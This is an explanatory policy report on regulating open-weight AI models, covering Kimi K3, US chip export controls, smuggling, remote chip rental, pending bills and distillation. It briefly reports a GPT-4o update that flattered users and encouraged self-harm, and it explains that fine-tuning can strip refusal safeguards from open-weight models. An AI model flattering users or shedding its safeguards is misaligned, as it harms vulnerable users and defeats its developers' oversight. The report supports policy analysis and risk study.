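# Regulating open-weight AI models: chip access, thresholds, safety testing and release rules

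## Open-weight models and the points at which they can be regulated

An open-weight AI model is one that anyone can download and run because its developer has published its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Meta's Llama and DeepSeek's R1 are well-known examples. The weights of closed models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude, stay with the developer or its partners, and customers use the models through an app or a programming interface. Once someone has downloaded an open-weight model, they can run it anywhere, and the developer cannot recall it. Whether the most capable open-weight models therefore need their own rules became a sharp policy dispute in the United States in 2025 and 2026. The proposed measures would limit the chips that developers train on, require safety tests, or restrict publication and use. Nearly all of them need a threshold to determine which models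 they cover.

### Weights and degrees of openness

A modern AI model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. During training, an algorithm runs examples through the network and adjusts the weights when the output is wrong. After enough examples, the weights hold what the model has learned. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying the finished weights costs almost nothing. The weights of Kimi K3, the Chinese model behind much of the 2026 dispute, can fit on one ordinary hard drive. They total 1.56 terabytes, according to the software developer Simon Willison (2026).

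Openness comes in degrees. A company may keep a model to itself, let the public use it through a chatbot, or let programmers connect their own software to it through an application programming interface (API). Some companies let customers adapt a model without giving them its weights. Others go further and publish the weights, and a few also publish the training data and code. Programmers use "open source" to mean that all three are published without restrictions on use.

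Most models that people call open source are not fully open. Meta published Llama's weights under a restrictive licence and did not release the training code, so outsiders can run and alter the model but cannot rebuild it. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) argue in *Beyond the Binary* that the weights matter most to a regulator because they are all anyone needs to repurpose a model. They think licence terms offer little protection. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but users in China allegedly used the models for military purposes.

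Closed weights stay closed only as long as the company keeps them secure. As of December 2025 nobody had publicly documented a confirmed theft of model weights, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the best-resourced attackers.

### What publication changes

A developer cannot recall a model once its weights are public, as two OpenAI models show. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, which it released with open weights later that year. Users were downloading that model more than 3 million times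 a month from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Removing a model from a hosting site deters casual users, but determined users will find a copy elsewhere. A developer can also publish a better version, but nobody has to install it.

After releasing the weights, the developer also cannot see how people use the model. A company that serves a closed model receives every request. It can check who its customers are, look for patterns of misuse and suspend accounts. It can also add filters that block dangerous questions or answers, but these are separate programs, and someone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware can leave them out.

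Developers also build safeguards into the weights by training models to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset, can undo this. Its ordinary uses are harmless, such as adapting a model to legal drafting or a minority language, but people have also fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can defeat any model's safeguards, so protective techniques can at best make removing them harder. Fine-tuning can also weaken safeguards by accident. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) cite research in which fine-tuning on common, benign datasets had this effect. Their paper, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, was written jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI. The clearest harm to date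 comes from modified open-weight image generators, which have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

How much of this should count against publication depends on the marginal risk, which is the risk that publishing a model adds to that already posed by other available models and tools. If an equally capable model is already on the internet, publishing another may add little risk. The idea is sound but hard to apply, because many releases that each add an acceptable amount of risk can together add a large amount.

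The lack of a gatekeeper also attracts people to open models. An organisation with sensitive records can run one on its own machines and send nothing to a third party. Shepard (2026) reports in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* that Chinese developers' open models have undercut their US rivals on price. Some research on how models work internally requires the weights, which an API does not provide. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former technology adviser to the Biden White House, said in Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* that losing access to all the Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research". The size of the economic benefit is less certain. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of open-weight models specifically, so they relied on estimates for open-source software and open science in general.

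### Kimi K3 and the dispute of July 2026

These arguments intensified when Moonshot AI, a Chinese start-up, introduced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. The launch post on its Kimi website described a model with 2.8 trillion parameters (here meaning weights), more than any previous open model. Moonshot immediately offered access through its own services and promised to release the full weights by 27 July. *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics* (Chang, 2026) reported that the company met this deadline.

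Moonshot conceded that K3 still trailed the two strongest closed models of the time, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The gap was small on many tests. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, K3 scored 93.5, against 92.6 for Claude Fable 5 and 94.1 for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the model card on Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* page. On FrontierSWE, a software engineering test, K3 scored 81.2, against 86.6 for Claude Fable 5 and 71.3 for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures call for some caution because Moonshot compiled them and ran many of the tests itself. However, *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reports that the independent tester Artificial Analysis also ranked K3 third on its general index and first among open models. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported in August that the UK government's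 AI institute put the best open models four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities.

According to a footnote in the model card, Moonshot's in-house coding test includes cybersecurity tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 10 of the 80 tasks because they triggered its cyber safeguards. Someone who runs K3 on their own servers can do so without such safeguards.

Moonshot AI released the weights under a licence of its own, the Kimi K3 License. It allows anyone to use, copy, modify, fine-tune and sell the model free of charge, with two commercial conditions:

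- A business that sells access to models needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use, if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over any 12 months.
- A product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the name "Kimi K3" prominently.

Neither condition applies to internal use, or to access through Moonshot's own products and certified partners. Both protect Moonshot's income and name. The licence's only requirement on harmful use is that users comply with applicable law. Willison observed that the earlier Kimi K2 licence had only the display condition, and gave Moonshot credit for calling K3 "open weight" and never open source.

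US officials and the industry reacted before the weights were released. Officials were considering a ban on Chinese models, according to *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* (Uko, 2026). On 24 July, Nvidia and Microsoft led an industry letter defending open weights. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a statement on the company's website that Anthropic had never advocated a ban and wanted other measures instead.

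### From chips to use

A government can act at several points between the chip factory and the model's user, and each measure applies at one or two of them.

Training a leading model takes tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, running for weeks or months. Export controls restrict access to these chips by requiring sellers to get a government licence before shipping them, or the machines that make them, to certain countries or buyers. They can slow foreign developers that domestic testing laws cannot reach.

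A law can regulate training runs by their training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). More compute has generally produced more capable models, and a developer can estimate the figure before the run begins, so legislators can set a compute threshold above which a developer has to report, test or take other precautions. Training compute is a less complete measure of capability than it used to be, because recent gains have come increasingly from refinement after the main run and from extra computing when the model is used.

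Distillation is a cheaper way for developers who are behind to narrow the gap. A developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher, and the student picks up much of the teacher's ability. The teacher can be a closed model, because the developer needs only its outputs, not its weights. Researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a teacher model, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Distillation cannot by itself carry a model past the best existing one. Measures against it have to start with the closed model. The company that runs the model can look for accounts harvesting its answers, and a government can penalise whoever is behind them.

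Once a model is finished, evaluators test how much it could help with harmful tasks such as a cyberattack or building a biological weapon. If the result crosses a capability threshold, the model gets extra safeguards, is delayed or is not released. An open-weight model needs more than the standard tests, because the version that poses the risk may be one that somebody has fine-tuned to remove the safeguards.

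A developer controls every copy of a model only until the weights are published. A release rule can forbid publication, attach conditions to it, or require the developer to give progressively larger groups access before the public.

After that, regulators can only reach the sites that host the files, the companies that sell access and the businesses that build on the model. This still gives them useful leverage over the largest models. Tse and colleagues argue that serving and fine-tuning these models takes so much computing power and expertise that the risk of misuse is concentrated among well-resourced actors. Most people will not run a 2.8-trillion-parameter model at home. On the day Moonshot published K3's weights, OpenRouter, a service that connects users with companies running AI models, already listed seven providers for it. Those providers could suspend a customer's account, but a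 state agency or a rich criminal group can rent or buy its own servers.

### Which measure bears on which worry

People who want regulation fear different dangers. In his statement, Amodei distinguishes the danger that an authoritarian government builds stronger AI than the United States from the dangers of misuse and of models with serious alignment problems, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions. A measure aimed at one danger may do nothing about another. Thresholds only determine which models a rule covers, so their effect depends on the rule.

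| Worry | Limits on chips and distillation | Pre-release testing | Rules on publishing weights | Bans on using foreign models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rival state with stronger AI | Direct: slows its developers | Little: the state can train in secret | Limited: keeps domestic weights from it, but not its own | Little: the state still has its models |
| Misuse by individuals or groups | Indirect: fewer capable models from developers beyond domestic law | Direct: can find dangerous abilities before release | Direct, for developers within the law's reach | Little: offenders are seldom law-abiding firms |
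| Models that act against their developers' intentions | Indirect, as with misuse | Direct, if the tests detect the problem | Partial: a developer can still withdraw a closed model | Some: keeps flawed models out of firms that comply |

Testing can limit misuse only for the models it covers. A US law can bind OpenAI or Meta, but it reaches Moonshot mainly through Moonshot's business with Americans. Anthropic's chief executive accepts that testing would have to be global to work, with the Chinese government taking part. He thinks limited cooperation is possible because China also has reason to fear biological weapons made with AI, but this is still more a hope than a plan.

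Amodei thinks open weights may make the third worry, loss of control, worse because guardrails and monitoring are so hard to apply to them. Tse and colleagues left loss of control out of their list of risks because, they say, no substantial evidence shows that open release aggravates it. Z.AI publishes open-weight models and has an interest in that finding. The two positions are closer than they look, because publishing a model does not give it bad aims but does make it impossible to withdraw. Tse and colleagues also warn that flaws in a widely used open model spread to everything that developers build on it.

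Whether a rival's models are open hardly matters for the first worry. Amodei argues that the most dangerous model may be one that a government trains in secret and gives only to its army and security services. Another country's testing laws and release rules would not apply to it. Amodei has a commercial stake, since limits on chips and distillation hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, although the ban he opposes would also do so. His case for chip controls depends on the factual claim that China cannot make enough advanced chips itself, and so needs American chips to build more powerful models than the United States.

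## Limiting access to advanced chips

The US cannot impose a testing law on a model that Moonshot trains in Beijing, but it can use export controls to limit access to the best chips for training it, because those chips depend on American technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, lists sensitive goods on the Commerce Control List. A company that wants to send a listed AI chip to China needs a licence from BIS. Officials refuse nearly every application under a "presumption of denial", but weigh each one on its merits under "case-by-case" review. The government can therefore loosen or tighten the controls without changing the list.

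The controls also apply outside the United States. Nvidia designs its chips in California and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, but the United States claims authority over them because TSMC's factories use American software and equipment. Since October 2023, the licence requirement has also applied to Chinese companies abroad, so a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Malaysia needs a licence just as its head office would.

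### The performance formula

BIS sorts AI chips by total processing performance (TPP). TPP is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length, which is how many binary digits the chip uses to store each number. Chips work faster on shorter numbers, so a chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers will often perform 2,000 trillion on 8-bit numbers, and its TPP is 16,000 either way. If the results differ between bit lengths, the highest counts. Exporters must leave out the faster speeds that manufacturers advertise for calculations in which many of the numbers are zero.

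TPP alone would leave a gap, because a buyer could wire together many small chips that each fall below the line. BIS therefore also uses performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. The main control covers a data-centre chip that meets either of two tests:

- a TPP of 4,800 or more
- a TPP of 1,600 or more and a performance density of 5.92 or more

A lower band covers chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. When BIS created this band, it let exporters notify officials in advance instead of applying for a full licence.

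Nvidia's H100, the standard chip for training large models in 2023 and 2024, performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second on a chip of 814 square millimetres:

- TPP: 989 × 16 = 15,824, more than three times the control line
- Performance density: 15,824 ÷ 814 = 19.4, also more than three times the line

The H20 is a version that Nvidia designed specially to meet the US limits for China, as Becher, in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, explains. It has the same area but performs only 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second:

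- TPP: 148 × 16 = 2,368, about half the main control line and just short of the lower band's 2,400
- Performance density: 2,368 ÷ 814 = 2.9, just short of the lower band's 3.2

### How many chips a training run takes

Suppose a developer wants to finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP, a very large one, in 90 days. No chip works at its peak speed throughout, because it spends time waiting for data from memory and from other chips. A utilisation of 40% is a reasonable assumption for a well-run cluster. The number of chips is then:

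chips = training compute ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × seconds)

In 90 days (7.776 million seconds), one H100 completes 989 trillion × 0.4 × 7.776 million operations, or about 3.1 × 10^21. A developer would therefore need about 32,500 H100s to complete 10^26 operations in that time. An H20 completes only about 4.6 × 10^20 operations in 90 days, so the developer would need about 217,000 of them. A developer with 32,500 H20s could still finish the run, but it would take about 20 months.

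The example assumes 16-bit arithmetic, equal utilisation for both chips and no long interruptions. It also leaves out experiments and failed runs. Training with 8-bit numbers could roughly halve both totals without changing the ratio between them. The H20's disadvantage is probably larger than calculated, because a cluster of 217,000 chips loses more time to breakdowns and communication than one of 32,500.

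| Nvidia chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | Chips needed for 10^26 FLOP in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 4.0 | 217,000 |
| H100 | 15,824 | 3.35 | 32,500 |
| H200 | 15,824 | 4.8 | 32,500 |
| B200 (Blackwell generation) | 36,000 | 8.0 | 14,300 |

The memory column shows a weakness of the formula. A finished model writes its answer one small piece of text at a time, and the chip often spends longer fetching the weights from memory than calculating with them. On that task, an H20 can match or beat an H100. This matters more than it did in 2023 because developers now refine models by having them write out and score millions of attempts at a problem. The formula measures what a chip can contribute to a conventional training run, but it understates how useful the H20 is for this later refinement and for serving customers.

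### The rules since October 2022

Joe Biden's administration tightened the controls step by step, and Donald Trump's has moved in both directions.

- **October 2022.** BIS imposed the first controls on AI chips. They covered chips that combined a score of 4,800 with a fast connection to other chips, of at least 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia slowed the connection, left the processing speed alone and sold the results to China as the A800 and H800.
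- **October 2023.** BIS dropped the connection test and introduced performance density, which caught both of those chips. Nvidia responded with the H20.
- **December 2024.** BIS added high-bandwidth memory, a component that AI chips need, and more kinds of chipmaking equipment.
- **January 2025.** The outgoing Biden administration issued a framework that would have limited chip exports to most of the world. The Trump administration abandoned it in May, before companies had to comply.
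- **April to July 2025.** The Trump administration stopped H20 exports to China by telling Nvidia that it needed a licence, then reversed course three months later.
- **December 2025 and January 2026.** Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the much stronger H200 to China, and BIS wrote the change into its licensing rules.

Nvidia twice designed a chip to stay within a published export limit, and each time BIS took about a year or more to respond. Chinese buyers could legally stockpile the chips in the meantime. DeepSeek reported that it trained V3, the base model for R1, on 2,048 H800s, one of the two chips.

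### H20 and H200 sales to China

The H20's return in July 2025 brought Nvidia little business. Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying it, and Nvidia reported only about $50 million of H20 sales for the quarter that ended in October 2025.

The H200 is a bigger concession, because it calculates as fast as an H100 and has faster memory. The January 2026 rule did not remove the licence requirement. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 qualifies easily. AMD's MI325X, at about 20,900, only just does. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips fail both tests. Applicants also have to meet conditions that include:

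- showing that the sales will not leave American customers short of chips
- keeping the volume for China to no more than half of what they sell to US customers
- having an independent laboratory in the United States test the chips before shipment

According to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), which carried a Reuters report, the House Foreign Affairs Committee disclosed in November that BIS had approved the sale of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026. Companies had asked to ship more than 3.4 million. If every approved chip were an H200, together they could complete 27 runs of 10^26 FLOP simultaneously in 90 days.

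Far fewer chips seem to have arrived. Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, reported in July that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, described deliveries to mainland China and Hong Kong as a "very small quantity". Reuters later reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that several big Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s. With that many chips, a company would need about 290 days to complete the 10^26 run, more than three times as long as in the example. Nvidia has since stopped shipping H200s to China despite holding some licences.

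The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. The Pentagon lists all four as alleged Chinese military-backed companies, though the listing does not in itself bar exports to them. Alibaba also makes the widely used Qwen family of open-weight models. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official under Biden, said these companies had received over 30 per cent of the chips sent to China, and asked whether the Commerce Department had seriously reviewed the risk. His percentage matches their share of the approvals, but nobody has broken down the deliveries by customer.

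Still, there are other reasons to doubt the review. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people with knowledge of the matter who said Kessler had pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals. The Commerce Department says the January rule imposes significant extra security requirements on applicants, and Nvidia says its approvals are strictly conditional and limited in volume.

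### Smuggling

Chips also reach China without a licence. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had long said he was certain that nobody was diverting the company's chips there, according to CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips*. But on 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," as Mollman (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*.

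Smugglers can divert chips at many points in the supply chain. Nvidia sells chips to computer makers, who build them into servers and sell those to data centres and cloud companies, some of which resell the servers or rent them out. A buyer in a country with looser rules can order servers for a local data centre and then send them on. In a 2025 Florida case, US prosecutors alleged that a group bought Nvidia chips through a front company and shipped 400 older A100s to China via other countries. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced the break-up of a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. At roughly $30,000 each, that is a little over 5,000 chips.

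Most of the hearing dealt with Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer. Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025 after inspecting its data centres. Mollman reports that Huang told the committee Megaspeed had seemed reluctant to show the inspectors certain boxes. Huang said he had still believed Megaspeed was not diverting chips. Senators also questioned him about his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials have accused of links to Chinese intelligence. China denies the allegation, and Huang denied giving her sensitive information.

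Nobody knows how many chips smugglers have moved. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand had entered China during 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If all 140,000 were H100s and a single developer could gather them, they would be enough for four of the runs in the example. But the range is too wide to settle how well the controls work. Smugglers also tend to deliver small batches to scattered buyers, which makes it hard to assemble a cluster of 32,500 matching chips.

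Location checks could make diversion harder. In one method, a trusted server sends a coded message that only a particular chip can answer, then times the reply. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. A smuggler can disconnect the chip, but the missing reply would raise suspicion. In the week of the hearing, Nvidia announced that it would require customers abroad that rent out AI chips to use its tracking software, Fleet Intelligence, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting.

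### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese developer can use advanced chips remotely without owning them or bringing them into China. For example, a Malaysian company can lawfully buy H100s for a data centre near Kuala Lumpur, if it has any licence it needs, and rent them to a developer in Beijing over the internet. The chips stay where the exporter said they would. US export law has mainly governed shipping goods and transferring technology, and BIS has not generally treated renting out computing power as exporting the chip.

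At the December hearing, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, cited reports that Chinese developers were using advanced American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to speed up model development (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Location tracking would not stop this, because the chips are where they are supposed to be. A rule would instead have to require cloud companies to find out who their customers are and what they are training. A developer could hide behind a shell company, but a customer who uses tens of thousands of chips for three months is hard to overlook.

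Renting out chips through the cloud leaves the United States with some control that it gives up by selling them. A cloud company can cut off a customer within hours, but no one can recall an H200 from a data centre in Shenzhen. Some supporters of looser rules therefore prefer rental to sales. Opponents of rental point out that a developer can copy the finished weights out of the data centre in a few hours and keep them after losing access to the chips.

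### The bills in Congress

Until now the executive branch has made most of these decisions. Congress is close to taking some of them over through the annual defence bill, formally the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). A senior House Republican released the text on 8 December 2026, and the House could vote on it within days, according to Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*. It was not yet law. The parts that concern chips come from three bills:

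- **The AI Overwatch Act** would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. It would also give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips, such as the H200.
- **The Chip Security Act** would have the Commerce Department require companies to track the location of advanced chips they ship abroad, or to monitor their inventories.
- **The MATCH Act** would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines. It would press allies, chiefly the Netherlands and Japan, to align their own controls within 150 days.

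The Blackwell ban would change less than it appears to, because Blackwell chips are already too powerful to qualify for case-by-case review. It would mainly stop a president from approving them, as Trump did with the H200. The chip-tracking requirement and Congress's power to block licences depart more from existing rules.

Two other bills help explain this package. The GAIN AI Act would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China. Congress dropped it from the previous year's defence bill after Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would extend export control law to the use of chips over a network. The new defence bill takes up the same idea and, according to McGuire, would make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips. How well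 this worked would depend on the department's definitions, because requiring a licence for every small rental would burden thousands of harmless customers.

McGuire also said that negotiators had softened the MATCH Act. An earlier version would have barred companies such as the Dutch firm ASML, which makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits, from servicing restricted machines in China, but they would now need permission. When lawmakers first moved to add the three measures in July, Beijing objected to the effect on other countries' industries (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

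### Do the controls hold back Chinese developers?

Chinese developers have often complained of a shortage of computing power. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told an interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. In its December 2025 paper on the V3.2 model, DeepSeek blamed a smaller training budget for the model's narrower knowledge of the world compared with leading closed models. At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Justin Lin, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance that a Chinese company would overtake the leading American ones within three to five years at 20 per cent or less. He said that American companies had far more computing power and could devote much of it to research, while his own team used most of its computing power to meet customers' demand.

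These speakers had some reason to exaggerate, since a shortage excuses a weaker product and strengthens a company's case for state support. But the DeepSeek paper is more persuasive than a general complaint, because it is a technical report that other researchers would check, and it attributes a specific weakness to a specific cause.

In 2025 the research group Epoch AI found that the United States had about three quarters of the computing power in the large AI clusters it had catalogued, and China had about 15 per cent. The true shares could be quite different, because the catalogue covered only a minority of the world's AI chips and Chinese companies are secretive about theirs.

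China's own production was also small at that time. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, could make no more than 200,000 that year. Bloomberg later reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its best model, the Ascend 910C, in 2026. By outside estimates, that chip performs about 780 trillion 16-bit operations per second, nearly four fifths the speed of an H200. The 879,000 chips that BIS approved in six months would supply almost twice as much computing power as Huawei's planned 910C output for all of 2026. This comparison is the best evidence that American licensing decisions still make a large difference to Chinese supply.

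The same figures suggest that the controls can do little to prevent a country from training a single large model. Even 200,000 Ascend 910Cs would match about 158,000 H100s on paper, enough for nearly five runs of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. Huawei's software is less mature and its chips would probably achieve lower utilisation, but a government that wanted one very large run could concentrate its chips on it. The main effect of a national chip shortage is to limit how many developers can train at that scale, how often they can experiment and how many customers they can serve.

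However, Moonshot's own tests and outside rankings indicated that Kimi K3 came close to the best American models of July 2026, almost four years after the first controls. DeepSeek had already shown in 2024 what a company could do with modest resources. Its V3 model activates 37 billion parameters for each token, a short piece of text, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. A standard estimate of training compute multiplies those two numbers together and then by six, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or a thirtieth of the run in the example.

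Chinese developers could have built these near-frontier models in several ways, only some of which support critics' claim that the controls have failed. They may have trained on H800s that they bought lawfully before BIS closed the gap, on rented chips or on smuggled ones, in which case the controls failed to block some access but the chips still mattered. They may have used distillation to make up for a shortage of chips. They may also have found more efficient methods, which a shortage gives them a strong reason to look for. Without the controls, Chinese models might have matched or passed American ones by now, but nobody can observe what would have happened. There is good evidence that the controls have hindered Chinese developers, but much weaker evidence of how many months of delay they have caused.

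A company without enough chips to serve its customers can publish its weights and let foreign cloud companies, which can get all the Nvidia chips they want, run the model for them. Several companies were already offering K3 on the day its weights came out. Chip controls on China may therefore give Chinese developers one more reason to release models openly, though none of them needs that reason. Once the weights are public, limits on China's access to chips don't stop anyone elsewhere from running the model. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. Training is one of them, because the largest runs need so many chips at once.

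### Can China overtake without American chips?

Amodei's argument in the statement Anthropic published rests on scaling laws. Researchers have found that a model's prediction errors fall at a steady, predictable rate as developers add computing power and enlarge the model and its data to match. Each further reduction takes several times more computing power than the one before. If the United States and China know the same methods, the country with far more chips should build the better model. Amodei therefore concludes that China, with its limited chip production, cannot overtake the United States without American chips. He accepts that distillation can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the frontier, but not past it.

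K3 does not refute this, because it was still behind the best American models. The two sides may not know the same methods, though, and a Chinese company that found a way to train ten times more efficiently could make up for a tenfold shortage of chips. That advantage would be hard to keep if the company went on publishing its weights and technical papers, as the leading Chinese open-weight developers do, because American companies could copy the method and apply it to more chips. A secret military project would not have that problem, since it would not publish its methods.

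A second reply is that Amodei's premise describes only China's current production. Huawei planned to make three times as many chips in 2026 as Kessler's ceiling for 2025. The argument holds only while China struggles to make chips in volume, which is why the argument's supporters want to restrict chipmaking machines as well as chips.

The argument is also about who leads, while much of the worry about open weights is about what a model can do, whoever leads. If a model can help a terrorist build a biological weapon, it matters little that an American company had a better one six months earlier. Amodei claims only that chip controls help indirectly with this danger. They can delay it, and the delay is worth having if governments and companies use the time to prepare defences.

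### Do the controls build up Nvidia's rivals?

Huang argues that selling to China under licence preserves American influence, while restrictions could help Huawei build a protected market, as EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* reports. A protected market would give Huawei revenue to spend on better chips. Most AI developers write their software for Nvidia's chips and find it costly to switch, but Chinese companies that cannot buy those chips have to adapt their software to Huawei's. Since many of these companies publish their models, developers in other countries might eventually do the same. Nvidia has an obvious financial interest in this argument, but it is a reasonable account of how a captive market can help a weaker producer.

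Supporters of Huang's argument that banning Nvidia's chips helps Huawei still have to show that Huawei lacks customers. If Huawei can already sell every chip it makes, a ban cannot increase its output this year. In that case, Nvidia's H200s would add to China's supply without replacing many Huawei chips. Huang's argument is stronger over five or ten years, because guaranteed demand would encourage investment in new factories. Restrictions on chipmaking machines would then matter more than restrictions on chips, and they do not push Nvidia's customers to Huawei.

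Beijing's behaviour is also a problem for Huang's argument. Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the H20 when Washington allowed its sale, so China's protected chip market was partly their own choice. Looser American rules cannot force China to depend on Nvidia. In late 2026 Nvidia was telling investors to expect no revenue from China, even though it had earned $2.4 billion there in the previous quarter from less advanced chips, according to Faisal.

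Huang also defended before the Senate committee Nvidia's view that the Chinese military was unlikely to depend on American technology, Mollman reports, after Warren challenged how the company had described the military risk in its licence applications. An army may well avoid relying on a foreign supplier that Washington can cut off. But it can benefit from a model that a Chinese company has trained on American chips without having to keep buying the chips, and if the company publishes the weights, the army can get them without asking.

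## Limiting distillation from closed models

Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, can partly make up for a shortage of chips. American AI companies and the US government accuse Chinese developers of using it on an industrial scale and thereby weakening the chip controls. Distillation is hard to regulate because it is also an ordinary technique that the big American labs use to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models.

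### How a model learns from another's answers

The student is usually a model that has already had its general training. To teach it a skill such as programming, a developer takes four steps:

1. Write thousands of prompts that exercise the skill, or have a model write them.
2. Send the prompts to the teacher through its API and save the answers, along with any reasoning that it shows.
3. Discard bad answers, for example by running the code to see whether it works.
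4. Fine-tune the student on the rest.

In the last step, the training algorithm goes through each answer one token at a time and adjusts the student's weights to make the teacher's choice more likely. It minimises the sum of −ln *p* over all the tokens, where *p* is the probability the student gave the teacher's token. A token with *p* = 0.1 adds 2.3 to the sum, while one with *p* = 0.9 adds only 0.1.

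The teacher model can also score answers that the student model generates, and the training algorithm then reinforces the high-scoring ones.

Fine-tuning a model on another model's answers takes very little computing power. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes a November 2024 paper from Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with GPT-4o mini and used the resulting 10,750 examples to fine-tune Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. If each example was 2,000 tokens long, the examples totaled 21.5 million tokens, compared with the up to 18 trillion on which Alibaba had trained its Qwen2.5 models. For a model of a given size, compute rises in proportion to the number of tokens, so one pass through the examples would have taken about a millionth of the compute used in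 the original training.

That comparison makes distillation look better than it is, because the student model still needed the original training. Distillation saves the developer the cost of finding good answers. Without a teacher model, the developer would have to pay experts to write them, or have its own model attempt each problem many times and keep the successful attempts.

Distillation limits how capable a student model can become because it trains the student to match the teacher's answers. A student that learned perfectly would only reproduce the teacher, including its mistakes, and a real student learns only from the prompts its developer chose to send. A developer can beat the teacher on some tasks by discarding its wrong answers, combining several teachers or adding reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions. But those gains come from the checking and the extra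 training, which needs chips. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

### The allegations

DeepSeek was the first company suspected of distillation. According to Just Security, a law and policy journal, Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extract large amounts of data through OpenAI's API in 2024. In February 2026 OpenAI complained about DeepSeek to US lawmakers.

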